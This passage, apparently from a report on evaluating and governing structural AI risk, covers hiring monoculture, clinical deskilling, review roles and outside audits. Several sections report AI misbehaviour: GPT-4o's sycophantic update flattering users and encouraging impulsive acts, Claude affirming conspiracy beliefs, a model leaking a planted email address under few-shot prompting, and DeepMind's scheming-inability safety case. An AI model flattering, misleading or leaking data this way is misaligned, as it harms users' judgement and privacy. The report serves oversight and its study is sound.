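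Applicants who get no interviews at first may still find work, since firms that fail to fill a post usually keep looking. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) discusses Kyle Behm, who was rejected repeatedly and later learned that the firms all used the same algorithm, which had apparently marked him down for a mental health condition. The paper also considers which candidates ultimately get jobs, as Kim and colleagues did in a simulation with one post per firm. When all firms used the same model, applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better on average, because the few the model favoured received several offers and could choose. Firms did worse, since the best applicants were less likely to find a post. The applicants' average also leaves out everyone who found no job, so it is a poor guide to what happens to someone like Behm. An evaluator who finds an excess of joint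 rejections should follow the people affected to see how long they stay out of work.

### Skill with the system switched off

The Polish colonoscopy study, in which adenoma detection fell by 6 percentage points, shows how to measure a loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues counted only examinations done without AI, so they measured the doctors' own performance. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the true fall could be much smaller or larger than 6 points. After the researchers adjusted for other recorded differences, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

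The study was not randomised and had no comparison centre without the tool, so detection may have been falling anyway. Three months is too short to show whether the fall lasts, and four busy centres in one country may not represent others. A stronger study would have centres adopt the tool on randomly chosen dates and keep measuring detection in unaided examinations for a year or more. The Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, at least has a prospective design and includes doctors with different levels of experience, who may not lose skill at the same rate.

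A drop in unaided performance does not necessarily harm patients while the tool is running. To judge this, an evaluator needs three detection rates: without the tool before adoption, with the tool now, and without it now. Suppose these were 28%, 34% and 22%. Detection would be 6 percentage points higher than before adoption when the tool worked and 6 points lower when it didn't. The 12-point gap between the current rates measures the hospital's dependence on the tool, and half of that gap is lost skill.

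An outage is an unplanned test of how much organizations depend on a system. Bommasani and colleagues note that over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, used the hiring vendor HireVue in 2023, and that a long HireVue outage could delay hiring at thousands of employers. After a shorter outage, an evaluator could ask each employer how it coped and how long the backlog lasted.

### Signs of lost autonomy in conversations

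There is no laboratory test for whether people still make up their own minds, as there is for an adenoma. The largest attempt to look for signs in real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude. The study defines people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's values, so the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. In severe examples, Claude told users that everyday events proved a conspiracy against them, or wrote dozens of romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word.

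The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of disempowerment was rarer. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

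Users showed signs of having actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and of having acted against their own values in 0.018%, for example by expressing regret over a message Claude had written. Sharma and colleagues regard these as lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never return to tell the assistant. At 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000.

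With rates this low, small classifier errors matter. If the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, it would produce about 750 false cases in this sample, compared with the roughly 1,140 cases that a rate of 0.076% represents. Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since "severe" counts as agreeing with "moderate". The first screening also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The researchers analysed single conversations, so they could not track someone who comes to rely on Claude a little more each month without ever having an alarming exchange.

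Anthropic has an interest in low rates. It supplied the conversations, and its models did the screening and the rating. But the researchers published unflattering findings and their classification prompts, which others can use to rate different assistants in the same way. Having Claude judge Claude is also a problem. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, though their test concerned right and wrong answers. A judge from another vendor would help only partly, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors between two kinds of AI judge from different vendors. It would be better for people outside Anthropic to rate a larger sample, with the users' consent.

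### Feedback through users' approval

Developers often train assistants partly on what users prefer. If users like replies that weaken their judgement, training could produce more of them, even though nobody at the company wants that and each user is free to choose. Sharma and colleagues found evidence of such a preference in real use. In feedback that Claude's users chose to submit, conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received thumbs-up ratings at a higher rate than the baseline.

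The other link concerns training. A preference model predicts which of several replies people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train an assistant. The researchers gave invented prompts to a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It sometimes gave a higher score to the reply with more potential to disempower.

Nobody has shown that the whole feedback loop occurs. Among the conversations users submitted, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The loop could have caused this, but different users may have started sending feedback, or users may have grown to trust the assistant more. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any particular model. A developer could test how training on users' ratings changes a model by training two versions, one with the ratings and one without,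 and comparing their replies to the same prompts.

Deployers can test their own systems for feedback loops. A hospital that retrains its length-of-stay model on discharge dates could hide the predictions from staff for a random sample of patients, if doctors judge this safe. If the predictions are more accurate when staff can see them, staff are probably helping to make them come true.

### What incident records leave out

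Reviewers can draw questions for a new review from records of past failures. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool that compares a planned product with 2,034 recorded AI incidents. A language model describes the product and the incidents by features such as their field of use, users and type of output. The tool ranks the incidents by shared features and similar wording, then drafts scenarios of how something similar could happen with the new product. Reviewers looking for structural risk would still have to work out which interaction caused an incident and whether the same interaction is present in the new deployment.

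A language model rated the tool's recommendations above a generic baseline's in 86.2% of comparisons. Tang and colleagues checked a sample of these ratings against people's, but they had also trained the ranking on a language model's relevance ratings. In a study with 21 people, participants considered a wider range of risks and used more evidence from incidents, but neither this nor the comparisons show that products became safer.

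Incident records are a poor measure of how common a harm is. Tang and colleagues' collection has 346 incidents from the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 from the following 20 months. Harm may have increased, but people may also have used more AI, reported more incidents or searched for them more thoroughly. Pan and colleagues would use such records to classify causes, not to calculate rates. For organisations that record exposure, they recommend a cycle in which staff report a failure, find its cause, correct it and check whether the rate then falls.

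Slow and diffuse harm barely appears in incident records, because people report an incident only when they notice an event and suspect the system. Someone turned down by ten employers sees only ordinary rejections, and a patient whose adenoma the doctor overlooked goes home with a clear result. Cover letters on Freelancer.com lost their usefulness gradually, so there was no single event to report. An empty incident log is therefore weak evidence against structural risk. Evaluators have to measure outcomes across everyone affected, such as the length of job searches or the number of cancers that appear between two examinations.

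### Triggers for action

A measure can trigger action if somebody has agreed in advance on a threshold, on who must respond when the measure crosses it, and on what they must do. Few of the measures above meet these conditions yet:

| Measure | Present use | What a trigger would need |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rates by group, for each position | Trigger for legal scrutiny in the United States | Enough applicants per position |
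| Staff performance without the system | Possible trigger | A baseline, a minimum standard and regular unaided work |
| People whom every system fails | Description | An agreed limit, and someone with authority over several deployers |
| Shared errors on test questions | Description | The same comparison on the deployer's own cases |
| Ratings of conversations | Description | A fixed classifier, checked by outsiders, for comparing releases |
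| Incidents | A single severe case can be a trigger; a trend only describes | Records of exposure |

Under the American four-fifths rule, a hiring procedure can attract scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most selected group's and the difference is statistically significant. Crossing this threshold doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, and a 2025 executive order has made the future of this area of law uncertain. The result depends on whether evaluators pool positions or examine them separately. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When Bommasani and colleagues examined positions separately, 10.6% of them crossed the threshold for Black applicants, and these positions received about a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. The rule would still miss people whom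 every employer rejects if they have no legally protected characteristic in common.

Setting a threshold also means trading off false alarms against late detection. Suppose a clinic's doctors have long found adenomas in 28.4% of unaided examinations, and carry out 200 of these each quarter. Chance alone typically moves the quarterly rate by about 3 points. If the clinic acts on a fall of 6 points, it will have a false alarm in about 3% of quarters, but it will notice a real fall of that size only about half the time. If it acts on a fall of 3 points, it will notice the real 6-point fall in about 85% of quarters, but it will have a false alarm in roughly one quarter out of six. The clinic could respond to the smaller fall with a modest step, such as more unaided practice, and consider withdrawing the tool only after the larger one.

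## Reviewers inside the organisation: roles, expertise and authority

A clinic that sets a threshold for unaided detection needs someone who can interpret the detection rate and someone who can withdraw the tool. These are often different people, and neither is likely to know everything a structural assessment has to cover. No published standard appears to specify who should take part in such an assessment. Safety engineering, corporate risk management and public guidance each supply some of the roles, but nobody has tested the full combination.

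### What each role can see

In the invented hospital ward, managers cut the nurses' rounds because the alerts seemed reliable, which left the alert model with fewer readings. Several people could each have known part of this.

The system owner is the manager responsible for the software's purpose, budget and results. She knows what the hospital hoped to gain, such as more nursing time, and she can get the contract and the staffing plan. She may also have promised savings that a critical review would put at risk.

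A safety engineer maps the control structure and leads the hazard analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that developers often lack the expertise for STPA, so a product team probably can't fill this role alone. The engineer could see that the model depends on the rounds, but might not know what nurses do when a shift gets busy.

Domain practitioners, in this case nurses, should help to choose the measures as well as comment on the results. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Kenneth Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University said that organisations often leave domain experts out when they define what to measure, and end up with misleading evaluations. The ward's monthly report left out patients whom nobody had found in time, and a nurse who had helped to design it might well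 have asked about them.

Operations staff keep the software, data and rota running, so they see outages, late readings and their colleagues' workarounds. Kroll and colleagues point out that maintenance work often produces early, weak signs of growing risk, which organisations preoccupied with new features tend to neglect.

A social scientist studies how people respond to targets, status and blame. She might ask what happens to a nurse who ignores an alert, or why managers trust one report so much.

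Security staff know who could tamper with the system and what its permissions allow. Lawyers know who is liable and what it would cost to leave the vendor. They should also notice when a rule shifts blame onto someone with little control. Kroll and colleagues call such a person a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish. After Uber's fatal crash in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, although the automated system had also failed. But a lawyer's job is to protect the organisation, and shifting blame to a nurse may protect it.

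People affected by the system, such as patients and their families, know what happened after the hospital's records ended. Some of them never use the system.

The review needs two more people to use this knowledge. One is an assigned critic, who looks for unsupported claims and plausible ways the system could cause harm. The other accepts the residual risk in writing, under their own name. This person must be senior enough to change the staffing or the contract, because otherwise their only option is to accept the risk.

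The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), which is non-binding guidance for public bodies, comes closest to an official list of team members. It recommends a team of senior leaders, data teams, AI practitioners, security staff, lawyers, domain experts and end users, ideally led by an "AI governance officer". Senior leaders set the risk appetite, which is how much risk the organisation will take in pursuit of its aims, and ideally the departmental board signs it off.

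That team would cover much of what the ward needs, but it has no safety engineer, social scientist or critic. Its end users include members of the public who use an AI product to get a service, but not people affected by a system they don't use. The governance officer is responsible for both implementing and overseeing AI policies, so it is unclear who checks the officer's own work. The UK Government encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with two central teams. This recommendation is especially useful for structural risk because those teams could then notice that several departments depend on the same model.

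### Who supplies evidence, who challenges it and who decides

In high-risk engineering, organisations sometimes write an assurance case, a set of limited claims about a system's safety with the evidence for each. Kroll and colleagues note that an assurance case can also assign people to make the claims, challenge them, and settle disputes. The hospital could divide a structural assessment of the ward in a similar way:

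| Question | Supplies evidence | Challenges it | Decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the system for, and which losses must the hospital avoid? | System owner, nurses, patients and families | Social scientist | Senior executive |
| How could an instruction or missing feedback lead to harm? | Safety engineer, nurses, operations staff | Assigned critic | System owner for the software; head of nursing for the rounds |
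| Can nurses overrule the system, and work without it? | Nurses, operations staff | Safety engineer, social scientist | Head of nursing |
| Who could tamper with the system, and who is liable for harm? | Security and legal staff | Nurses, assigned critic | System owner |
| Could the hospital leave the vendor? | Legal and operations staff | Assigned critic | Senior executive |
| Is the residual risk acceptable? | Safety engineer, in a written summary that everyone above can correct | Assigned critic, who can write to the board directly | Senior executive, by name |
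| Did the hospital act on the findings? | System owner | Internal auditors | Board |

The second row has two deciders because the system owner can change the software but not the nurses' timetable. If she alone received the finding, she would probably ask the vendor for better alerts and leave the rounds as they were.

The executive can avoid, limit, transfer or accept the risk, which are the four options in the UK guidance. Transfer needs the most care. A contract can require the vendor to pay when an alert fails, but it doesn't help a nurse reach the patient sooner, and a hospital that expects compensation has less reason to pay for the rounds.

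Few organisations could fill every role with a different person. Jacob Metcalf, of the research institute Data & Society, told the National Academies workshop that smaller organisations and those outside the technology industry may have no capacity for a responsible AI team. The UK guidance lets one person hold several responsibilities. A small clinic could reasonably ask one doctor to be both domain practitioner and safety lead, and borrow a critic from a neighbouring clinic. The person who wants the system should not be the only one who challenges the evidence and accepts the risk.

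### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies commonly divide responsibility for risk into three lines of defence. The first line is the people who build or run something and are responsible for its risks. The second line, risk and compliance staff, sets rules, gives advice and challenges the first line's decisions. The third line, internal audit, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

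Under this arrangement, a structural assessment belongs mainly to the second line. The system owner, nurses and operations staff in the first line provide the evidence, and internal auditors later check whether the hospital held the review and acted on it. The reviewers should describe the interaction and what a remedy has to achieve, but leave its design to the system owner, because otherwise they would have to judge their own work at the next review.

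A second-line risk team can find a serious risk and still make no difference. Kroll and colleagues describe how a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk department found that the bank's bonds were vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The department then changed core assumptions in its risk model. About two and a half years later, after interest rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. The analysts had the expertise to find the problem, but they worked in a culture where people rejected findings that threatened growth.

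The three lines can also fail together if they rely on the same evidence. On the ward, the managers, the risk department and the auditors might all use the same monthly report, in which the alerts appear to improve as emergencies rise. Checking the same faulty figures three times is little better than checking them once, so at least one line should collect its own evidence, for example by reading the log of emergencies.

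Risk departments also tend to look for losses to their own organisation. Cover letters on Freelancer.com lost their value without any obvious loss to the companies that sold writing tools, so even a competent second line at one of those companies could have missed the harm. The agreed list of losses has to include losses to outsiders, or nobody in any of the lines will have a reason to look for them.

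### Evidence on who should take part

There is little direct evidence on who should be on a review team. Kroll and colleagues report that a sociologist was a particularly valuable critic in a hazard analysis of a machine-learning system by Jatho and colleagues (2023). Kroll co-authored that study, so his later paper is not independent confirmation of it. The finding makes a sociologist worth inviting, but one case can't show whether the discipline or the person's talent made the difference.

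Appointing a critic may have less effect than expected. Kroll and colleagues cite Nemeth and colleagues (2001) on experiments with assigned devil's advocates, who had limited effects when their dissent was not authentic or when others in the group saw it as a procedural exercise. These experiments were on team dynamics, not reviews of AI systems, where a critic may have weeks to collect evidence. They still suggest choosing a critic who already has doubts about the project. A critic also needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Kroll and colleagues warn that without these, the organisation gets only the appearance of scrutiny.

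People from different backgrounds may notice different hazards. Most pulse oximeters, the clips that measure oxygen in the blood, are far less accurate on darker skin. Earlier studies had treated the error as acceptable, and the US Food and Drug Administration issued a formal alert only in 2021. Kroll and colleagues report that Black engineers, who make up 5% of American engineers, did much of the work that exposed the problem. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that the link between a team's diversity and safety needs more empirical study, since most research on team diversity has measured productivity and profit.

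Companies seldom consult affected people early enough to change a design. In a study of the American AI industry, summarised by Kroll and colleagues, Kallina and colleagues (2025) found that firms involved stakeholders mostly to learn about commercially relevant concerns, and overwhelmingly began late in development. Firms rarely included people who don't use a product but are affected by it. For a tutoring system, that pattern would mean asking students whether they like the interface after the university has signed the contract, without consulting the graduate tutors at all.

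Wikipedia's ORES project, which built models to help volunteers judge the quality of edits, went further. Community members could raise problems, audit test versions, adjust settings and relabel training data, and they resolved many errors and biases. Kroll and colleagues attribute this to the whole project being organised around participation, so a company shouldn't expect the same result from a single workshop.

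Even a well-timed consultation will miss some risks. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, surveyed 960 people in the United States in August and September 2025. Each participant read one of 24 scenarios about a fictional chatbot, based on 12 kinds of failure. About half read only a description of how someone was using the chatbot, then said what could go wrong. Of these answers, 27.8% mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output and 26.7% mentioned invented facts. Participants rarely mentioned failures that begin before anyone sees an output, such as problems with how developers collect data or their failure to explain a model's limits.

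The survey doesn't represent the American public, since 93% of participants already used generative AI. Most scenarios also asked people to imagine themselves as the user, which Li and colleagues acknowledge may have discouraged thoughts of misuse. Still, people named a much wider range of harms when given a concrete situation than when asked for their general opinion of the technology, and those who didn't use generative AI mentioned problems with data collection more often. Reviewers should therefore include non-users among the people they consult and describe a specific day on the ward to them. They should look for upstream problems, such as the terms of a contract, themselves.

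### When testers' doubts don't stop a release

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They had not identified the problem as sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users given the new version in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI relied on these results and released the model despite the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

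The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked, because the trial measured users' approval and the update had been trained partly on that approval. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If people like flattery, a model trained this way will do well in such a trial. The testers were almost the only people whose judgement didn't depend on users' approval, but their concerns carried less weight because they couldn't express them as a figure.

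OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the trial results look good. It also said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch, add evaluations for sycophancy, and give more weight to hands-on testing. These changes address the right weakness, because they give testers' concerns a formal place in the decision. But OpenAI announced them within days of withdrawing the update, so the announcement shows what the company intended but not whether a tester's doubts have since stopped a release.

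### Automated reviews at Meta

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of the risks that new products and features pose to privacy and society (Allyn and Bond, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, 2025). Human reviewers had previously examined most changes before release. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision with a list of requirements, and the team itself would confirm that it had met them. According to the documents, Meta was considering automating reviews even in sensitive areas, such as AI safety and risks to young people.

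Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that it audited automated decisions, and that it would still use human expertise for new and complex issues. In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation, and that an internal memo gave the move from manual to more automated reviews as a reason. Meta doesn't appear to have published figures showing whether the automated process misses more risks than people did.

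Automation applies the same rule to every team and frees experts from approving routine changes, so they have more time for difficult ones. Its weak point is deciding which changes are low-risk. That decision relies on a product team's answers to the questionnaire, and a structural risk may come from many small changes that each look harmless. On the ward, cutting the rounds wasn't a change to the software, so the software team would have had nothing to report.

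A company could check the automated process by sending randomly chosen approvals to human reviewers who don't know the original decision. Suppose one approval in 200 conceals a serious problem, and that reviewers recognise such a problem whenever they see one. If they examine *n* approvals, their chance of finding at least one is:

chance of finding a problem = 1 − 0.995^*n*

With 50 approvals the chance is 22%, and with 300 it is 78%. A small audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the automated reviews work. Real reviewers would also overlook some problems, particularly those that appear only when several products interact.

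### How reviews become rituals

An organisation can keep all of its human reviewers and still learn little from them. Kroll and colleagues describe people who carry out risk management as an end in itself, whether or not it reduces risk. Producing many irrelevant documents can be worse than producing none, because they hide the choices that matter. Organisations also engage in what researchers call symbolic compliance, adopting the visible signs of a safety process to satisfy a rule while changing as little as possible.

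When a project runs late, teams often make up the time by cutting safety work. The USS Scorpion is the only submarine that the US Navy has lost in an accident since it introduced its hull safety programme. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from the Scorpion's overhaul to return it to service sooner. Managers who dislike bad news make the problem worse. Meta's chief operating officer, for example, once named her conference room "Only Good News".

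Reviewers may also gradually stop seeing a danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. People break a safety norm, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions the breach seems normal. Her main case was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen erosion in the rubber seals of the booster rockets on earlier flights, and each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor argued against flying in freezing weather. Earlier, supporters of a launch had to show that it was safe, but by then its opponents had to show that it was unsafe.

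*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* identifies four causes, all of which could affect the ward even if nobody lies or behaves recklessly. Pressure to save nursing time discourages objections. Months without a known disaster look like proof of safety. The people who keep the log of emergencies don't report to the people who set the rounds, so information doesn't reach those who need it. And the hospital's risk staff may become so used to working with the software team that they stop checking its claims.

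The paper cites a systematic review of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail that found similar dynamics in every sector. It recommends that safety staff report to people not responsible for meeting the launch date, and that every formal objection receive a written reply. Written replies make objections harder to forget and let later reviewers compare the managers' reasons with what happened.

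Kroll and colleagues also recommend premortems, in which team members imagine that the project has already failed and explain why. This lets people voice doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal. A premortem can also become a ritual if nobody has to act on the answers. A reviewer who suspects this could ask for the last three findings that delayed a launch or changed a design. A long run of reviews with no such findings would suggest that the organisation takes few risks or that its reviews have little effect.

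### Limits agreed in advance

Large technology companies already bind themselves in one area, the reliability of their online services. Site reliability engineering, a discipline that Google developed, gives each service an error budget, the amount of failure the company will tolerate over a period:

error budget = (1 − reliability target) × length of the period

A service that must work 99.9% of the time is allowed about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Once that time is used up, engineers can delay new features until reliability recovers.

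Kroll and colleagues argue that the budget moves the politics of negotiations between reliability engineers and product developers to an earlier stage. This is more convincing than the claim in the discipline's standard textbook that the budget removes the politics. Leaders agree on a limit before they know which launch it will delay, so an engineer who objects later doesn't have to win the argument again. Leaders can usually still override the limit, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written analysis afterwards. OpenAI's testers were allowed to voice their doubts about GPT-4o, but nobody had agreed beforehand how much those doubts should count.

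The hospital could set a similar limit before it reduces the rounds. For example, four-hour rounds might resume automatically if more than 10 of every 100 deteriorating patients go unnoticed until an emergency. An executive who wanted to keep the longer interval would have to explain why to the board. In the invented figures, the reduced schedule leads to 25 such emergencies, so the limit would apply as soon as the ward had enough cases to measure the rate.

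An error budget also has drawbacks as a model for safety. It treats some failure as acceptable, which is reasonable when a website is slow but much harder to defend when patients are affected. An error budget also works partly because an outage loses the company money and damages its reputation. When graduate tutors lose work or freelancers lose a way to show their ability, the company that caused the harm may lose nothing, so its leaders have less reason to agree to a limit or respect it. Kroll and colleagues conclude that in such cases the pressure has to come from outside, such as from regulation.

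### What frontier developers promise

Developers of the most capable AI models publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance, which covers who makes, challenges and checks decisions about risk, was 20%. Scores ranged from 7% for Cohere to 49% for Anthropic.

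The frameworks were best at describing how a company decides whether to develop or release a model, where ten of the 12 scored at least 50%. They had much less to offer on who can object:

| Feature | What the ratings found |
|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Eight companies scored 0%; Anthropic scored highest, at 75% |
| People who challenge management | Seven companies scored 10% or less; the highest score was 50% |
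| Internal audit of AI risks | Seven companies scored 0%; Microsoft scored highest, at 50% |
| Risk committee of the board | OpenAI and Naver scored 90%; nine companies scored 10% or less |
| Protection for staff who speak up | Anthropic and G42 scored 90%; eight companies scored 10% or less |

A company can score highly even when it is unclear who has authority. Anthropic's risk officer approves training and deployment decisions and also oversees the company's safety policy, and Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the role belongs to the first or second line of defence. OpenAI's safety advisory group reviews evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can make decisions without it.

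A company that adopted the best governance commitment from any of the frameworks on each criterion would score 75%. Stelling and colleagues therefore suggest that the problem is a lack of adoption, since banks and airlines have long had risk officers and internal auditors. This is plausible, but a company may publish a promise more readily when it faces little pressure to keep it.

The ratings measure published commitments, but a company could have strong reviewers whom its framework doesn't mention, or impressive committees that rarely meet. The scoring also involves judgement, and one of the raters, Siméon Campos, had helped to propose the risk management model that the criteria follow. The frameworks also change, and during the study Anthropic released a new version of its policy that no longer committed it to pause unilaterally. Because the frameworks concern catastrophic risks, they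 contain little about who would notice tutors losing work or doctors losing skill.

### Whether reviewers should work inside product teams

An organisation can place reviewers in the teams whose systems they review. These embedded reviewers attend ordinary meetings, so they hear about a change while it is still easy to reverse. They also know what the documents leave out. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* observes that the expertise needed to evaluate the most advanced systems accumulates where people build them, which makes it hard for people elsewhere to keep up. An embedded reviewer on the ward's software project could have learned about the shorter nursing rota months before a yearly review.

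The same closeness makes reviewers less likely to raise problems. They may depend on the product manager for their next promotion, and the small anomalies they see every week come to seem normal. In the usual example, Boeing's 737 MAX, Boeing employees representing the American aviation regulator, the FAA, did much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee. A congressional investigation also found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns.

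That case is stronger evidence against using embedded reviewers in place of independent checks than against having them at all, because the FAA's mistake was to rely on Boeing's staff to do the regulator's job. An organisation can use embedded reviewers to find risks and have somebody else decide whether the risks are acceptable. The risk department should then decide the reviewers' pay and promotion, and reviewers should move to another team before they have approved too much of one team's work. Internal auditors could repeat a sample of their reviews using the original evidence.

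For the ward, the hospital could second a nurse to the software team for a year. She would report to the head of nursing, not to the system owner, and could send objections straight to the board. The hospital would have to answer any objection in writing before cutting the rounds.

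## Outside reviewers and public bodies

A nurse seconded to a software team can take her objection to the hospital's board, but the board can ignore it. She also can't find out whether the software is causing the same trouble in other hospitals. Outside reviewers could help with either problem, though a reviewer who solves one may not help much with the other.

### What insiders cannot do

People inside an organisation can judge whether a safeguard works or a residual risk is acceptable, but they will struggle to convince outsiders because their employer gains from a reassuring answer. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, checked the argument using non-public material from the company. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic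 Risk Report* says the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This criticism of the argument doesn't mean the risk is high, but Anthropic's own staff would have found it harder to publish.

Sometimes an organisation lacks the right people for a review. A small clinic may have no safety engineer and nobody who studies how staff respond to targets, but it can hire people with these skills for a few weeks. They don't have to be independent to be useful, as long as the clinic doesn't present their advice as an independent check.

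Even honest, expert insiders can't see effects that span several firms, and neither can a consultant who sees only one client's records. Bommasani and colleagues could study 156 employers only because the employers' vendor, pymetrics, agreed to share its data, and another vendor could refuse.

An organisation should decide what it wants from an outside reviewer before it looks for one. Otherwise it may hire a reviewer for their expertise and then advertise the review as independent.

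### Five kinds of reviewer

A third-party reviewer is outside both the organisation under review and any of its customers or contractors with a stake in the result. Working for a separate company isn't enough, because an auditor who hopes the client will hire her again next year also has a stake. The table shows the usual position of each kind of reviewer, though most entries have exceptions.

| Reviewer | Access | Independence | Skill | Who pays | Power to compel change |
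|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracted auditor | What the client agrees to show | Weak if the client chooses the auditor | Audit methods; knowledge of the field varies | Client | None beyond the contract |
| Embedded evaluator | Internal systems, staff and documents, within agreed terms | Depends on who selects the evaluator and controls publication | Strong on AI models, weaker on workplaces | Varies | None, unless the terms provide for escalation |
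| Licensed verification organisation | Depends on the law and the client | A licence can set minimum rules | Fields named in the licence | Client, or a shared fund | None; others act on its findings |
| Regulator | Legal powers within its remit | Independent of any one firm, but open to lobbying and political pressure | Uneven | Taxes or industry fees | Orders and penalties |
| Civil society groups and academics | Public products, complaints, data that firms or the law release | No client to please, but they have funders and causes | Knowledge of affected people; technical skill varies | Grants and donations | Publicity, complaints, lawsuits |

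The reviewers with the best access to a company are often there by invitation. Legal power doesn't guarantee access. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a Michigan case in which the state's unemployment agency relied on an outside developer, FAST Enterprises, for data about the agency's automated system. When the state's auditor general requested data, the agency failed to supply credible, complete records on time, which hampered later audits.

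Kalkar and colleagues separate upstream information, such as training data and test results, from downstream information, such as complaints, operating logs and how staff oversee the system. Developers hold the upstream information, while deployers hold whatever downstream information has been collected, which is often none. A structural assessment depends mostly on downstream information, so a reviewer with complete access to a developer could still know very little about a hospital ward that uses its model.

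### An auditor's account of its own work

Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, says it draws on more than ten years of real-world audits. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* shows how the company turns a test into a grade. In the worked example, a tester puts someone's email address into a model's context and then tries to get the model to reveal it. An early version of GPT-4 never revealed the address when it had no example of a leak to imitate. It did so in 51% of trials after one example and in 84% after three.

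Eticas converts each rate into a severity and bases the grade on the worst one, so the model gets an E, the lowest grade. The model's refusals held only against people who made little effort to get past them, and an average would have hidden this. Grading by the worst result is good practice for structural findings too.

Eticas, which sells audits, wrote this account itself. The example's figures come from a public benchmark, not a client's deployed system. Eticas also keeps most of its severity thresholds private, so outsiders can't check whether a second auditor would give the same grades. The example doesn't show how often an audit led a client to change anything, though prompting changes is the purpose of a design review.

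### Reviewing a safety case from a distance

Google DeepMind published a safety case (an assurance case about safety) for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The company argued that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review of that safety case by six outsiders, who worked about one day a week for three months.

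DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and had an opportunity to comment on a draft near the end. For the rest, the reviewers relied on published documents, which left them unable to judge several basic matters:

- They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.
- The case did not define "severe harm", so they had to choose their own definition. They settled on losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
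- They did not know whether the "model" included its tools, long-term memory and safeguards.
- "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.
- They had no hazard analysis from DeepMind and no estimate of the risks it had accepted, so they could not assess the residual risk.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers give reviewers a description of the system and its surroundings, and they mention the control structure used in STPA as one way to diagram the surroundings. Reviewers should also receive the hazard analyses and an explanation of how long the safety case remains valid. A structural reviewer would need most of this information before starting. If some evidence has to stay secret, the developer should say that it exists, explain what it contributes to the argument, and where possible show it to trusted reviewers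 under controlled conditions.

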